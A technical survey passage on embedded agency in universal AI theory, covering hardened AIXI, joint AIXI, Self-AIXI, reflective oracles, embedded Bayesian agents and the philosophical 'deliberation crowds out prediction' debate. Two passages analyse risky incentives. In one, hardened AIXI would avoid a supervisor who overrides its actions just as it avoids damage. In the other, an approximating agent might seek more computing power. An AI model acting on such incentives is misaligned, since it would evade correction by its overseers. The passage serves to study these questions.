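The proof considers one sequence of percepts at a time. Hardened AIXI's choices depend only on the percepts, so at step $i$ it chooses $a^*_i$ whatever actions have taken effect before. The probability that the actions $a'_{1:t}$ take effect and the percepts $e_{1:t}$ arrive is therefore

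$$\mu(e_{1:t} \parallel a'_{1:t}) \prod_{i=1}^{t} f(a'_i \mid a^*_i, h'_i).$$

Summing this over all possible $a'_{1:t}$ gives $\mu_f(e_{1:t} \parallel a^*_{1:t})$, by the definition of $\mu_f$. Ordinary AIXI in $\mu_f$ has an accurate record of its choices, so after the same percepts it also chooses $a^*_i$ at each step. It therefore receives each sequence of percepts with the same probability as hardened AIXI. Since rewards are part of the percepts, the expected rewards are equal. This argument would not work with ordinary AIXI on the left side, because its choices depend on which actions took effect.

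Wyeth interprets hardened AIXI as dealing optimally with computable action corruption, which is true only in the sense that AIXI deals optimally with any environment. Hardened AIXI has the same trouble as AIXI with traps and unlucky priors. For example, it might enter a room that permanently damages it on the first visit, or forever avoid a harmless one.

Hardened AIXI also inherits AIXI's ability to learn. If $\mu$ and $f$ are computable, then $\mu_f$ is too, so it has positive weight in AIXI's mixture and on-policy convergence applies. In the long run, hardened AIXI correctly predicts the rewards it will receive, including the losses from corruption.

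### A fault that swaps two actions

This example reuses the ten pulls on two levers, without the trap. L gives a reward of 0.5, and R gives 1 in world A, which has weight 0.4, and nothing in world B. This time, a fault in the agent's computer makes it pull the opposite lever from the one it chooses. Both agents consider this possible in principle, because their mixtures give a tenth of the total weight to versions of A and B in which the levers' effects are swapped.

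Suppose the world is A. Both agents start by choosing R, but the fault makes them pull L, and they receive 0.5. Ordinary AIXI's record shows that it pulled L and received 0.5, which fits both A and B. In a swapped world, an L on the tape would have produced 1 or 0, so AIXI rules out the swapped worlds and chooses R again. Hardened AIXI's reconstructed history shows that it chose R and received 0.5. This is impossible unless the levers are swapped, so hardened AIXI chooses L to find out what lever R pays.

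| Step | Ordinary AIXI chooses | It pulls | Reward | Hardened AIXI chooses | It pulls | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R | L | 0.5 | R | L | 0.5 |
| 2 | R | L | 0.5 | L | R | 1 |
| 3 to 9 | R | L | 0.5 each | L | R | 1 each |
| 10 | L | R | 1 | L | R | 1 |
| Total | | | 5.5 | | | 9.5 |

Ordinary AIXI keeps trying to test R until the last step, when a test is no longer worthwhile. It then chooses L and pulls R by accident. Hardened AIXI earns 9.5, as much as ordinary AIXI would earn if somebody had wired the levers the wrong way round. In world B, both agents earn 4.5.

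When its actions are corrupted, hardened AIXI learns to choose the action whose corrupted version it prefers. Wyeth notes that an agent that predicts its own actions from a joint distribution would not do this, because it selects the action it prefers to see take effect.

### Believing in free will

Wyeth claims that hardened AIXI believes it has free will exactly when it has it, where free will means that the action the agent computes is the one that takes effect. Its belief is as strong as the weight it gives to environments in which the tape determines what its body does. The rival environments compute what its body does from the physics of its computer, as in Christiano's argument that AIXI might conclude its choices have no effect.

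To compare these environments directly, the agent has to observe its own actions, as a robot can by watching its arm. Wyeth considers the case in which the percepts always reveal exactly which action took effect. Hardened AIXI then loses no information by ignoring its record, because it can read the same actions from its percepts. The theorem does not require such percepts, and in the lever example the agent detected the fault from rewards alone. But seeing its arm would help the robot distinguish a corrupted lift from debris that slipped out of its grip. The difference matters if the robot leaves the room, because it would leave the slippery debris behind but take a damaged computer with it.

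As long as nothing interferes, the recomputed action always matches the one the agent sees itself perform. An environment that reads the action from the tape therefore predicts it with certainty, while one that relies on physics must predict the result of a very complicated computation. Even if the physics-based environment gave each visible action a probability of 0.9, after about 66,000 actions it would lose the 10,000-bit head start that Christiano first suggested.

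When engineers stimulate the computer, the tape may contain the action "lift" while the arm drops its load. An environment that includes the physics of the electrodes can predict the drop, but one that always follows the tape cannot. The best predictor follows the tape while the computer is undisturbed and uses physics for the effects of any interference. Wyeth expects AIXI to find such a combination, informally assuming that any theory people can easily describe has a reasonable weight in the mixture.

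His argument is strongest when the agent's actions are hard to predict, but for some periods they may be easy to predict. If the robot lifts debris every time, a program that always predicts a lift does as well as one that reads the tape. Experience then provides no evidence for one over the other, so their relative weights depend on the prior.

"Exactly" is also too strong. The robot may wrongly believe it is in control when it first enters a radioactive room. And if an electrode forces it to lift when it was going to lift anyway, it can't detect the interference from its percepts.

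Wyeth suggests that people may resemble hardened AIXI more than ordinary AIXI. People hear their own words and see their own hands, but these are percepts. A separate memory of the decision itself is harder to identify, and people may reconstruct their decisions when they look back. Wyeth acknowledges that this argument is far from rigorous.

### Learning to avoid the anvil

Wyeth's answer to the anvil problem depends on training. Before giving the agent powerful actuators, engineers would let it learn about the outside world and would interfere with its computer in mild, reversible ways. The interference follows the laws of physics, so an agent that already knows some physics can describe it with a short program. The agent's experience would then be consistent with a simple program in which light blows disturb a few actions and a heavy blow permanently disturbs all of them.

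Suppose an agent can earn a total reward of 50 over the rest of its life. If it drops an anvil on its computer and the anvil does no harm, it learns something that raises this total to 60. If the anvil ends its control over its body, it earns nothing more. Dropping the anvil is worthwhile if the probability of harm is below one sixth. An agent that puts this probability at 0.05 expects 57 from the experiment and goes ahead. If the engineers' tests raise the probability to 0.9, it expects only 6 and does not drop the anvil.

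The tests can have this effect on hardened AIXI, which sees the altered actions as departures from its choices. Ordinary AIXI would treat them as a friend's mistakes. Hardened AIXI still has to extrapolate from light blows to the impact of an anvil, so it relies on a prior that favours the same law governing both. It learns that a blow to its computer can stop its body from carrying out its choices, but it never comes to believe that the choices themselves depend on the computer.

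Commenters on Wyeth's proposal objected to Hutter's comparison with people who believed in souls, since those people had pain to protect them. One pointed out that people who cannot feel pain injure themselves, for example by walking on a damaged foot until it becomes infected and needs amputation. Wyeth agreed that including something like pain would be wise. Designers would not have to explain to AIXI what its body is, and AIXI would receive the pain signals long before it understood them. He thought his training procedure would ideally teach the agent to protect itself even without pain, but engineers would have to keep it safe until it had learned enough.

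Pain helps ordinary AIXI only if the penalty for damage is high enough. In the radioactive room, a penalty of 3 a day would reduce the robot's expected earnings from 10 to 7. This is still more than the 5 available on the clean floor, so the robot would return and actually earn about −1. Only a penalty above 5 would keep it away. Hardened AIXI can learn how harmful the radiation is without a penalty, but a penalty could protect it while it learns.

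### What recomputation requires

The equality in Wyeth's theorem holds for any corruption function, but the agent can be sure of learning about the corruption only if the function is computable. This condition allows random faults if a program can calculate their probabilities. However, if another AIXI took over the agent's body, no program could calculate the other AIXI's actions in general, so the mixture might not contain the right environment.

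Hardened AIXI also needs some control over its actions to use what it learns about corruption. If a fault replaces every action regardless of what the agent chose, the theorem still applies, but both sides of the equation equal the reward that the fault produces.

The recomputation has to be exact. If the agent breaks a tie between two equally good actions by tossing a coin, and tosses it again whenever it reconstructs its past, it would be wrong about its earlier choice half the time. An error at the first step can affect every later one, because the agent calculates each choice from the history reconstructed so far. Radiation that damaged the agent's memory of its percepts could cause similar errors.

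A real approximation of AIXI would face this problem even without damage, because its choices would change as it gained computing power. Suppose it had little time to think on its first step and chose L, which gave a reward of 0.5. Later, with a faster computer, it calculates that it should have chosen R, so it reconstructs a history in which R gave a reward of 0.5. If it can see from its percepts that it pulled L, it will conclude that something interfered, when it had only made a worse choice.

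Wyeth suggests that such an agent might come to regard all its past mistakes as corruption and infer that more computing power reduces corruption. That would give it a reason to seek more computing power. He has not been able to prove that this would happen, because the approximations may be unstable while they converge.

Hardened AIXI also does not distinguish damage from deliberate correction. If a supervisor overrides its actions and this reduces its reward, the agent has the same reason to avoid the supervisor as to avoid the radioactive room. Agents that use the learning rules Langlois and Everitt found unable to avoid self-damage have no such incentive, because those rules ignore both kinds of interference.

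Hardened AIXI can learn that it is part of the world only from the effects of interference on its actions. Wyeth thinks that observing that computers exist might not be enough for it to consider this possibility, but he is not certain and cannot think of a case where the limitation would matter in practice.

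## The view that an agent should predict its own actions

Hardened AIXI can learn that its body sometimes fails to carry out its choices, but it assigns no probability to the choices themselves. Other researchers think an agent should predict its own actions the same way it predicts everything else, and should learn from those actions.

### What an agent's actions can tell it

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) use situations with several agents to argue that an agent should predict its own actions. Suppose two drivers approach a narrow bridge from opposite ends, and each will stop if the other seems likely to drive on. To predict the other driver, each has to predict what the other expects of them. A driver whose model of the world leaves out their own behaviour has no basis for that prediction.

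The other argument for this view is that agents often resemble one another. Several AI systems may run on the same underlying model, and related animals share genes. Agents with different origins may also arrive at similar solutions to the same task. When agents resemble one another, one that finds itself choosing to cooperate learns something about what the others will choose. AIXI cannot use this information, because it updates its weights only on percepts.

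Self-prediction also removes the difficulty Christiano raised about connecting the action tape to a simulated universe, because hypotheses that can generate actions as well as percepts do not need an action tape.

### Joint AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter study the most direct way to build an agent that predicts its own actions, which they call joint AIXI. Each hypothesis $\lambda$ is a program, which may be random, that generates a history of alternating actions and percepts. The mixture $\xi_J$ is a weighted sum of these hypotheses, with more weight on simpler ones. It is a joint distribution over actions and percepts, except that some probability is lost when programs stop.

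To evaluate an action, joint AIXI conditions on it. The prediction for the next percept is

$$\xi_J(e_t \mid h_t a_t) = \sum_{\lambda} w(\lambda \mid h_t a_t)\,\lambda(e_t \mid h_t a_t), \qquad w(\lambda \mid h_t a_t) = w(\lambda \mid h_t)\,\frac{\lambda(a_t \mid h_t)}{\xi_J(a_t \mid h_t)}.$$

This formula uses $w(\lambda \mid h_t a_t)$ where AIXI's uses $w(\nu \mid h_t)$. A hypothesis that gave the action a high probability gains weight as soon as the agent considers taking it, before any percept arrives. Joint AIXI plans as AIXI does, taking the best action at every future step, but with these predictions.

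In the cat parasite case, one hypothesis might describe an infected agent and another a healthy one. With the same rates as before, when joint AIXI considers petting the cat, the weight of the infected hypothesis rises from 0.2 to 0.43. Joint AIXI therefore leaves the cat alone, whereas AIXI would pet it.

### An environment that copies the action

Joint AIXI scores its hypotheses on how well they predict the agent's actions as well as the world. Wyeth and Hutter show that this can make it predict rewards poorly even in the simplest environment, where the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives the same number as its reward. AIXI's mixture learns this rule whatever the agent does, because it contains a program that copies the action to the reward and so never makes a wrong prediction. For the joint mixture, there is an infinite sequence of actions along which the probability of the correct reward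 falls short of 1 by at least a fixed amount infinitely often. The product of these probabilities therefore goes to zero, whereas in AIXI's mixture it never falls below a fixed positive number.

The result follows from a 2011 theorem by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane about predicting some of the bits in a sequence when an adversary chooses the rest. Scoring hypotheses on how well they predict actions can make reward predictions worse. For example, hypothesis C treats each action as a coin toss and copies it as the reward. Hypothesis D lists the eleven actions that the agent is about to take, copies the first ten as rewards, and stops after the eleventh action without producing another reward. If D is 11 bits longer than C, it starts with 1/2,048 of C's weight. By the time the eleventh reward is due, C has given the actions a probability of 1/2,048 and D has given them a probability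 of 1, so the two have equal weight. Together they give the correct reward a probability of only one half. AIXI does not score environments on the actions, so an environment that stopped at the same point would still have 1/2,048 of the weight of the copying one.

If some program could generate all the agent's actions, the problem would eventually disappear, because a program that both generated and copied the actions would predict the entire history. The sequence in the theorem therefore cannot be computable. Joint AIXI's planning is too hard for any hypothesis in its mixture to carry out, so the mixture is not guaranteed to learn to predict the agent's actions. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions.

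Nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose such actions. In the copying environment, an agent that understood the rule would choose 1 every time, and its mixture would soon learn to predict that. Joint AIXI would remain in the situation the theorem describes only if it kept returning to the worse action forever, in a pattern no program could generate.

### What normalisation repairs

Solomonoff normalisation makes up for the probability lost to programs that stop by dividing the probability of each possible next symbol by the sum of those probabilities. For example, if the mixture assigns a probability of 0.5 to the correct reward and 0.01 to the wrong one, with the other 0.49 lost to programs that stop, normalisation raises the probability of the correct reward to 0.98.

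With this change, Wyeth and Hutter show that in any deterministic environment in AIXI's class, the probability that the normalised joint mixture assigns to the next percept approaches 1. This holds whatever actions the adversary chooses, as long as the history never ends. They expect that the result does not extend to environments that involve chance, but this remains open.

The two theorems together show that the original mixture's error is to keep assigning probability to the history ending. Normalisation doesn't change the ratio between the probabilities of the right and wrong rewards, so the wrong reward's probability must already vanish before normalisation. If the missing probability is interpreted as the chance of death, as Martin and colleagues do, then joint AIXI would repeatedly assign a substantial chance to dying at the next step in a world that never kills it, whereas AIXI's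 estimate of this chance goes to zero.

### Joint hypotheses without evidence from actions

Wyeth and Hutter also describe a mixture that keeps the joint hypotheses but updates their weights on percepts alone:

$$w(\lambda \mid h_t) \propto w(\lambda) \prod_{i<t} \lambda(e_i \mid h_i a_i).$$

The probabilities that a hypothesis assigns to actions no longer affect its weight. This has been described as arguably the more natural definition. Up to a constant factor, the new mixture assigns any sequence of percepts at least as much probability as AIXI's mixture does. It therefore learns the copying environment whatever the actions are.

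The new mixture also gives the percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that joint AIXI's mixture $\xi_J$ gives them, because $\xi_J$ is simple enough to be one of the new mixture's hypotheses. This hypothesis predicts the next percept evidentially. The new mixture thus combines evidential and causal predictions, and its weights shift toward whichever better predict the percepts. Wyeth and Hutter describe this as giving some weight to both decision theories while judging them by causal standards.

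Suppose two predictors start with equal weight. If the agent pets a cat, the evidential predictor gives illness a probability of 0.43, and the causal one gives it 0.2. Petting the cat leaves both weights at 0.5 until the agent observes the outcome. If the agent falls ill, the evidential predictor's weight rises to 0.43/0.63, or about 0.68. If it stays well, that weight falls to 0.57/1.37, or about 0.42.

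### Conditioning on an action or on a whole policy

An agent that treats its choices as evidence must also decide how many of them to count. Everitt and colleagues define two sequential versions of evidential decision theory. Action-evidential decision theory predicts the next percept by conditioning on the past and the next action:

$$P(e_t \mid h_t, a_t).$$

Policy-evidential decision theory also conditions on everything the agent plans to do for the rest of its life, including what it would do in situations that may never arise:

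$$P(e_t \mid h_t, a_t, \pi_{t+1:m}).$$

They describe the difference as between "what I do next" and "the kind of agent I am". Joint AIXI uses the action-evidential rule. Wyeth and Hutter note that this is arguably short-sighted, because the agent plans its later actions but does not treat them as evidence in advance.

In an example from Everitt and colleagues, an agent can pay a doctor to test for the cat parasite and remove it, and may later meet a kitten. The policy-evidential agent reasons at the start that it would not pet the kitten, concludes that it is probably healthy, and does not see the doctor. The action-evidential agent draws no conclusion about the parasite until it meets the kitten, so it pays for the treatment.

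A simplified version shows the size of the effect. The infection rate is 0.2. Treatment lowers utility by 1, and an untreated infection lowers it by 10 before the kitten appears. The agent has developed an allergy that makes petting unpleasant, so it will certainly decline to pet the kitten. Its model still assigns petting a probability of 0.9 for infected agents and 0.3 for healthy ones, and gives both the same probability of seeing a doctor. The action-evidential agent expects to lose 0.2 × 10 = 2 without treatment, so it gets treated. The policy-evidential agent conditions on its plan not to pet the kitten, which lowers the probability of infection to 0.02/0.58, or 0.034. It expects to lose only 0.34 without treatment, so it doesn't get treated.

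The policy-evidential agent has treated a decision forced by its allergy as a sign of good health, because its model of itself does not include the allergy. It has gained no information from outside. The action-evidential agent can make the same mistake, but only when the kitten arrives, and by then either the infection has done its damage or the doctor has removed it.

In the variants of Newcomb's problem that Everitt and colleagues examine, agents following either evidential rule take one box. They also refuse to look inside the opaque box beforehand, because they would take both boxes once they had seen the contents. Everitt and colleagues judge a rule by how much utility it gets. They consider neither evidential rule a final answer, because evidential agents do well in Newcomb's problem but badly in the parasite problem.

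They also admit that their model omits the connection between an agent and an exact copy of it. If the agent plays against a copy running the same source code, the copy defects exactly when the agent does. This connection is logical, not causal, so their causal graphs have no arrow for it.

### Self-AIXI

An agent can predict its actions without treating them as evidence about the world. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya et al., 2023) introduces Self-AIXI, an idealised agent of this kind designed to replace AIXI's exhaustive planning with learning. AIXI searches the whole tree of possible futures afresh at every step. Game-playing programs such as MuZero save some of that effort by training a policy to predict the moves that their search selects. Self-AIXI relies on such predictions as far as possible.

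It has two mixtures. The environment mixture $\xi$ is like AIXI's and learns from percepts. The policy mixture $\zeta$ covers the policies the agent might be following and learns from its actions. A policy that predicted the agent's last action well gains weight, but this has no effect on the environments. Self-AIXI then chooses the action with the highest value of

$$Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h_t, a) = \sum_{\pi} \omega(\pi \mid h_t) \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h_t)\, Q^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_t, a),$$

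where $\omega$ gives the weights of the policies. The term $Q^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_t,a)$ is the reward to expect in environment $\nu$ from taking $a$ now and following $\pi$ afterwards. The only maximisation is over the present action. For every later step, the agent uses its prediction of what it will do.

On this view, the value of an action depends on how much the agent trusts itself to choose well later. In the earlier example of ten pulls on two levers, now without the trap, L always gives a reward of 0.5 and R is untested. The agent considers two policies for its later pulls: always pull L, or test R as soon as possible, if it hasn't already, and then stick with the better lever.

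| First pull | Total if it then always pulls L | Total if it then tests R and uses the result |
|---|---|---|
| L | 5 | 6.5 |
| R | 4.9 | 6.7 |

If the testing policy has weight $p$, pulling R first is worth $4.9 + 1.8p$ and pulling L first is worth $5 + 1.5p$. Self-AIXI pulls R only if $p$ is above one third. With a smaller $p$, it predicts that it is too unlikely to use what the test would reveal. AIXI would pull R whatever $p$ is, because it assumes that it will use the information.

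Like the formula, the calculation keeps the policy weights fixed while the agent compares actions. Wyeth points out that the paper is inconsistent about this, and he thinks the weights were meant to respond to the action being considered. If they did, a first pull of R in the example would rule out the policy of always pulling L, and the agent would value R at 6.7 and L at 5.

Once the agent acts, its choice becomes data for $\zeta$. If the choice was better than the one $\zeta$ predicted, $\zeta$ can learn to predict such improvements. The next choice then improves on an already better prediction. This works fully only if the class of policies in $\zeta$ contains Self-AIXI's own policy. Catt and colleagues require this but leave investigating suitable classes to future work.

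### How reflective oracles supply a grain of truth

Adding the agent's policy to the class of hypotheses does not obviously solve the problem, because the addition changes $\zeta$, which may change the agent's policy. The class would then contain the old policy but not the new one. Meulemans and colleagues describe the same loop for two agents that predict each other. If each adds the other's policy to its hypotheses, both agents' best responses change, and the added policies may be out of date. The agents need a class that already contains the policies they will adopt when they use it, and finding such a class is called the grain-of-truth problem.

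Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a way to avoid this circularity in 2015, using reflective oracles. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions such as "Is the probability that this machine prints 1 greater than 0.5?" The machine may itself query the oracle.

A reflective oracle can handle such questions without contradiction because it may answer at random when the true probability equals the threshold in the question. For example, a machine might query the oracle about whether it is more likely than not to print 1, then do the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answers yes, the machine always prints 0, and if it always answers no, the machine always prints 1, so both answers are false. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the machine prints 1 half the time. That probability equals the threshold, so the random answer is allowed.

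An agent can use the oracle to choose. Suppose it has two actions whose values lie between 0 and 1. It describes a machine that prints 1 with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(Q(a_1) - Q(a_2)\bigr)$$

and asks whether that probability is above one half. With values of 0.7 and 0.4, the probability is 0.65, so the oracle says yes and the agent takes $a_1$. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, and the agent takes either action. The agent is therefore itself a machine with access to the oracle, and a mixture over all such machines includes it. The process that generates the history is now among the hypotheses, provided the rest of the world is too, and the usual convergence theorem covers the agent's actions as well as its percepts.

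The oracle is not computable, but Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed in 2016 that a limit-computable one exists. Wyeth and Hutter regard this as a serious advantage over AIXI, whose exact choices are not limit-computable. They add that an agent with such an oracle has unlimited computation, so it is unclear how the agent would reason about improving itself.

### Why joint and separate beliefs then nearly agree

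Wyeth uses a reflective oracle to repair joint AIXI. His self-reflective AIXI has one joint mixture over all machines with access to the oracle. Like Self-AIXI, it maximises only over its present action and predicts its later actions. He prefers this to full planning because full planning assumes that the agent will control all its future actions.

Predicting its own actions would help the robot in the radioactive room. AIXI keeps going back because each time it plans to lift the debris. Self-reflective AIXI learns from the same record that it tends to drop things in that room, so it moves to the clean floor. Unlike hardened AIXI, it doesn't need to recompute its past choices, because it predicts what its body will do, whatever the cause.

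One might expect a joint mixture to differ greatly from the two separate mixtures of Self-AIXI. Wyeth shows that with a reflective oracle, each gives every finite history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it. Write $\xi^{\zeta}(h)$ for the probability of a history $h$ when the policy mixture supplies the actions and the environment mixture supplies the percepts. A machine with the oracle can alternate between the two mixtures and so generate whole histories, which makes $\xi^{\zeta}$ one of the joint hypotheses. Therefore

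$$\xi_J(h) \geq c\,\xi^{\zeta}(h),$$

where $c$ is the weight of that hypothesis. In the other direction, one can split the joint mixture into its predictions of percepts and its predictions of actions. The percept predictions are an environment in Self-AIXI's class, with some weight $w$, and the action predictions are a policy in its class, with some weight $\omega$. So

$$\xi^{\zeta}(h) \geq w\,\omega\,\xi_J(h).$$

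The second step requires the oracle. Without it, a program that can approximate the probabilities of whole histories from below may not be able to approximate the probability of the next percept given an action in the same way, so the two halves of the joint mixture may not belong to the separate classes.

Self-AIXI can therefore learn to predict as an evidential agent would, even though its actions never change the weights of its environments. One of its environments already contains the joint mixture's reasoning, and that environment gains weight if it predicts percepts better than the others. Wyeth concludes that Self-AIXI can approximately learn that it is part of the world, and that self-reflective AIXI can learn that it is not.

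The constants still matter for early decisions. If $w$ and $\omega$ are both $2^{-20}$, the two probabilities may differ by a factor of about a trillion. Spread over a million steps, this difference is small per step, but on the first step the two agents can disagree about nearly everything. An agent that meets a parasite or a copy of itself only once may never get the evidence that would resolve this disagreement.

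### Playing against a copy

Wyeth expects learning from its own actions to affect how an agent plays against copies of itself, but has not studied this. Meulemans and colleagues build their theory around such learning. They call a hypothesis that describes the agent and its environment together a universe, and an agent with a mixture over universes an embedded Bayesian agent. At each step, the agent chooses an action, updates its weights over universes on that action, receives a percept, and updates the weights again on the percept.

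One version of the agent plans its entire future using predictions conditioned on its actions, as joint AIXI does. Other versions plan one or a few steps, then rely on predictions of their own later actions. Meulemans and colleagues chose the action-evidential rule partly because it allows new forms of cooperation. They also note that current foundation models estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily allow causal interventions. This makes the theory a better description of such models, but it gives no reason to think that conditioning leads to good choices.

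In the main example, an agent plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma and has conclusive proof that its opponent is an exact copy of itself. If both cooperate, each gets 2 points. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the opponent does, defecting gets the agent 1 more point than cooperating. An agent that treats its action as a free input therefore defects, and so does its copy.

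An embedded agent playing against a copy of itself might give equal weight to two universes, one in which both players cooperate and one in which both defect. When it considers cooperating, it rules out the universe where both defect and predicts a reward of 2. When it considers defecting, it rules out the other universe and predicts a reward of 1. It therefore cooperates, as does its copy, and each earns 2.

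The agent's beliefs link the two simultaneous moves, because the agent is uncertain which universe it is in and its action is evidence about that. Neither universe contains a causal link between the moves. The agent can cooperate without being sure that it faces a copy. If it thinks the opponent will match its move with probability $p$ and otherwise choose independently, cooperating is worth $2p - 1$ more than defecting, so it cooperates when $p$ is above one half.

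Meulemans and colleagues measure how strongly the prior links a policy $\pi$ to an environment $\nu$ by

$$S = \log_2 \frac{w(\pi, \nu)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}.$$

In the example, the universe where both cooperate has weight 0.5. The universes where the agent cooperates have a total weight of 0.5, as do those where the opponent cooperates, so $S = \log_2(0.5/0.25)$, which is 1 bit. If the agent's beliefs about the two players were independent, each of the four combinations would have weight 0.25 and $S$ would be 0. The agent would expect the opponent to cooperate with probability one half whatever it did itself, so it would defect, for an expected payoff of 2, rather than cooperate, for an expected payoff of 1. Meulemans and colleagues prove in general that an embedded agent with independent beliefs behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent with the corresponding environment mixture.

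They argue that a preference for simplicity produces such links on its own. If an agent takes 1,000 bits to describe, two unrelated agents of this size add 2,000 bits to the description of a universe, while two copies add little more than 1,000. They prove that a universal simplicity prior always links policies and environments to some degree. On average over universes drawn from the agent's own prior, these linked beliefs predict at least as well as the independent beliefs obtained by separating them. They may still predict worse in the universe the agent is actually in, and an agent that mistakes its opponent for a copy will cooperate and get nothing.

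The prior also does not distinguish the correlations an agent should act on from those it should ignore. When the agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its copy, the same decision procedure produces both moves. In the parasite case, petting the cat and falling ill have a common cause that no decision can change. The mixture represents both correlations in the same way, so an embedded agent that cooperates with its copy will also avoid petting the cat if its beliefs link petting to infection.

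An AIXI-like agent could make the same choices as an agent that uses the joint mixture if it were certain of a single environment whose percepts follow the mixture's conditional predictions. Meulemans and colleagues concede this but object that the AIXI-like agent would then have no uncertainty about its world. That certainty would affect its behaviour if it explored by sampling hypotheses, as in Thompson sampling.

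To ensure a grain of truth, they extend the reflective-oracle construction to whole universes. They also construct an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, which is a universal predictor that programs in its own hypothesis class can consult. With either construction, the agents can predict one another consistently, because each agent's hypotheses include universes where the others are predicting it.

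### Ortega's agent predicts its actions but does not learn from them

Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, also begins with hypotheses that generate entire histories, but treats the agent's own actions as interventions. The weights respond only to what the world does:

$$w(p \mid h_t) \propto w(p) \prod_{i<t} p(o_i \mid h_i, \mathrm{do}(a_i)).$$

Here $p$ is a program and $o_i$ is an observation, which may include a reward. The update is the same kind as in Wyeth and Hutter's percept-only mixture, but Ortega's agent chooses actions differently. It predicts which action would come next in the history and samples from that prediction, rather than maximising reward.

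An agent that acts in this way has a particular reason not to treat its own actions as evidence. Suppose two programs predict the same responses from the world, but one assigns probability 0.9 to the agent lifting a piece of debris and the other assigns 0.1. If the agent weights the programs equally, it lifts the debris with probability 0.5. If it lifts and counts this as evidence, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1, and the probability of lifting next time rises to 0.82. A chance choice would start to become a habit, although the agent had learned nothing about the debris. Under Ortega's rule, the probability stays at 0.5 until the agent gets evidence from the world.

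| Agent | What each hypothesis describes | Does its own action change its beliefs about the world? | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint AIXI | Whole histories | Yes | Plans all its future actions |
| Self-AIXI | Policies and environments, separately | No | Maximises one step, predicts the rest |
| Self-reflective AIXI | Whole histories, with a reflective oracle | Yes | Maximises one step, predicts the rest |
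| Embedded Bayesian agent | Whole histories | Yes | Plans some or all of its future actions |
| Ortega's agent | Whole histories | No | Samples from its predicted actions |

Ortega's agent treats other agents' actions as evidence because it receives them as observations, and this is how it learns to imitate. In his main theorem, a random gate determines at certain points whether the world or the agent supplies the next action. The agent cannot tell in advance which will happen, so it makes the same prediction in both cases. If the odds that it must act never exceed some fixed number, its total expected divergence from the actions the world would have supplied is finite. When those actions are deterministic, the expected number of mismatches is also finite. Reward maximisation is one of many patterns the agent can learn this way.

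Ortega's argument against learning from one's own actions uses two programs that predict the same responses from the world after every history and action. An evidential agent gains nothing in this case, because its action cannot help it predict the world. The two universes in the prisoner's dilemma differ in what the opponent does as well as in what the agent does. If Ortega's agent gave them equal weight, it would cooperate or defect with equal probability and expect the opponent to cooperate with probability one half in either case. If it then saw the opponent cooperate, it would rule out the universe where both defect. It would cooperate in the next round because that continues the pattern, even if defecting would earn it more.

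## Whether an agent can weigh an action it expects not to take

Joint AIXI evaluates an action by conditioning on it, so it needs a probability for each action before it chooses one. Some philosophers argue that nobody should assign probabilities to their own actions while still choosing among them. Isaac Levi summed up this view as "deliberation crowds out prediction", and Wolfgang Spohn had defended a similar view in 1977.

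Levi (2007) distinguishes two theses in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*. The weak thesis is that a person choosing among several options has to regard each as a serious possibility, and so cannot be certain of rejecting any of them. The strong thesis is that the person should not assign probabilities to the options.

### Bets on one's own choice

Both philosophers argue from a common way of measuring belief. If someone would pay at most 70 cents for a bet that returns $1 when it rains, they give rain a probability of 0.7.

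Suppose a diner values red wine at 7 and white at 3, in the same units as her bets. She is offered a bet that costs 10 and returns 15 if she orders white. She buys it and orders white, because that gives her 3 + 5 = 8, which is more than 7. A second bet costs 4 and returns 6 if she orders white. She turns it down and orders red, because the bet would leave her with only 3 + 2 = 5. Both bets cost two thirds of the prize, so a diner with a fixed betting rate for white would have accepted both or refused both. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, uses figures like these to reconstruct Spohn's argument. The diner cares only about the net gain, which she can collect whenever she likes, so she has no betting rate for her own order and, if probabilities are betting rates, no probability for it.

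Levi considers a bet on the option she prefers, which returns 10 if she orders red. If she buys the bet for 9 and orders red, she ends up with 8. If she buys it for 9.99, she ends up with 7.01. She gains at any price below 10, so her betting rate for red is 1. If this is also her probability, she is certain to order red, and under the weak thesis white is no longer one of her options. Rules of rational choice are supposed to exclude some of a person's options, but here they have nothing to exclude. Levi avoids this result by refusing to assign the probabilities. He calls them "a useless epiphenomenon as far as deliberation is concerned", though he does not claim that assigning them would be contradictory.

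These bets are unusual because the diner controls her own order. If the waiter were going to choose the wine, the diner might prefer red but think white more likely, and her preference would not affect what she paid for a bet on white. In Levi's view, a person can treat an event as something to choose or as something to predict, but not as both at once. He applies this restriction only to the present choice, and allows people to predict their own later choices as they would predict anyone else's.

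Spohn has a simpler argument that doesn't involve bets. To make a decision, a person needs to know what each act would lead to and how much they would like the result. The probability of the act itself is not part of this calculation. Spohn writes that the decision maker "chooses the act he likes most – be its probability as it may".

### Replies to Spohn and Levi

In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek (2016) rejects the link between probabilities and bets. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so, he would lie awake worrying. The bet changes the probability it is supposed to measure, and a bet on what one will order does the same.

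Rabinowicz agrees that a deliberating person has no ordinary betting rates for their options. He concludes that betting rates are an imperfect measure of belief, and describes an arrangement that could measure a person's probability for their own choice without disturbing it. The diner agrees to a price of 30 for a bet that returns 100 if she orders red, before learning whether she will have to buy the bet or sell it. As long as she has no idea whether she will buy or sell, the agreement gives her no reason to favour either wine. If her probability for red is 0.5, buying would gain her an expected 20 and selling would lose her an expected 20. A cautious diner who judges the agreement by its worse side will accept it only if the price matches her probability. Rabinowicz admits that such complete ignorance is rare, so the method has little practical use.

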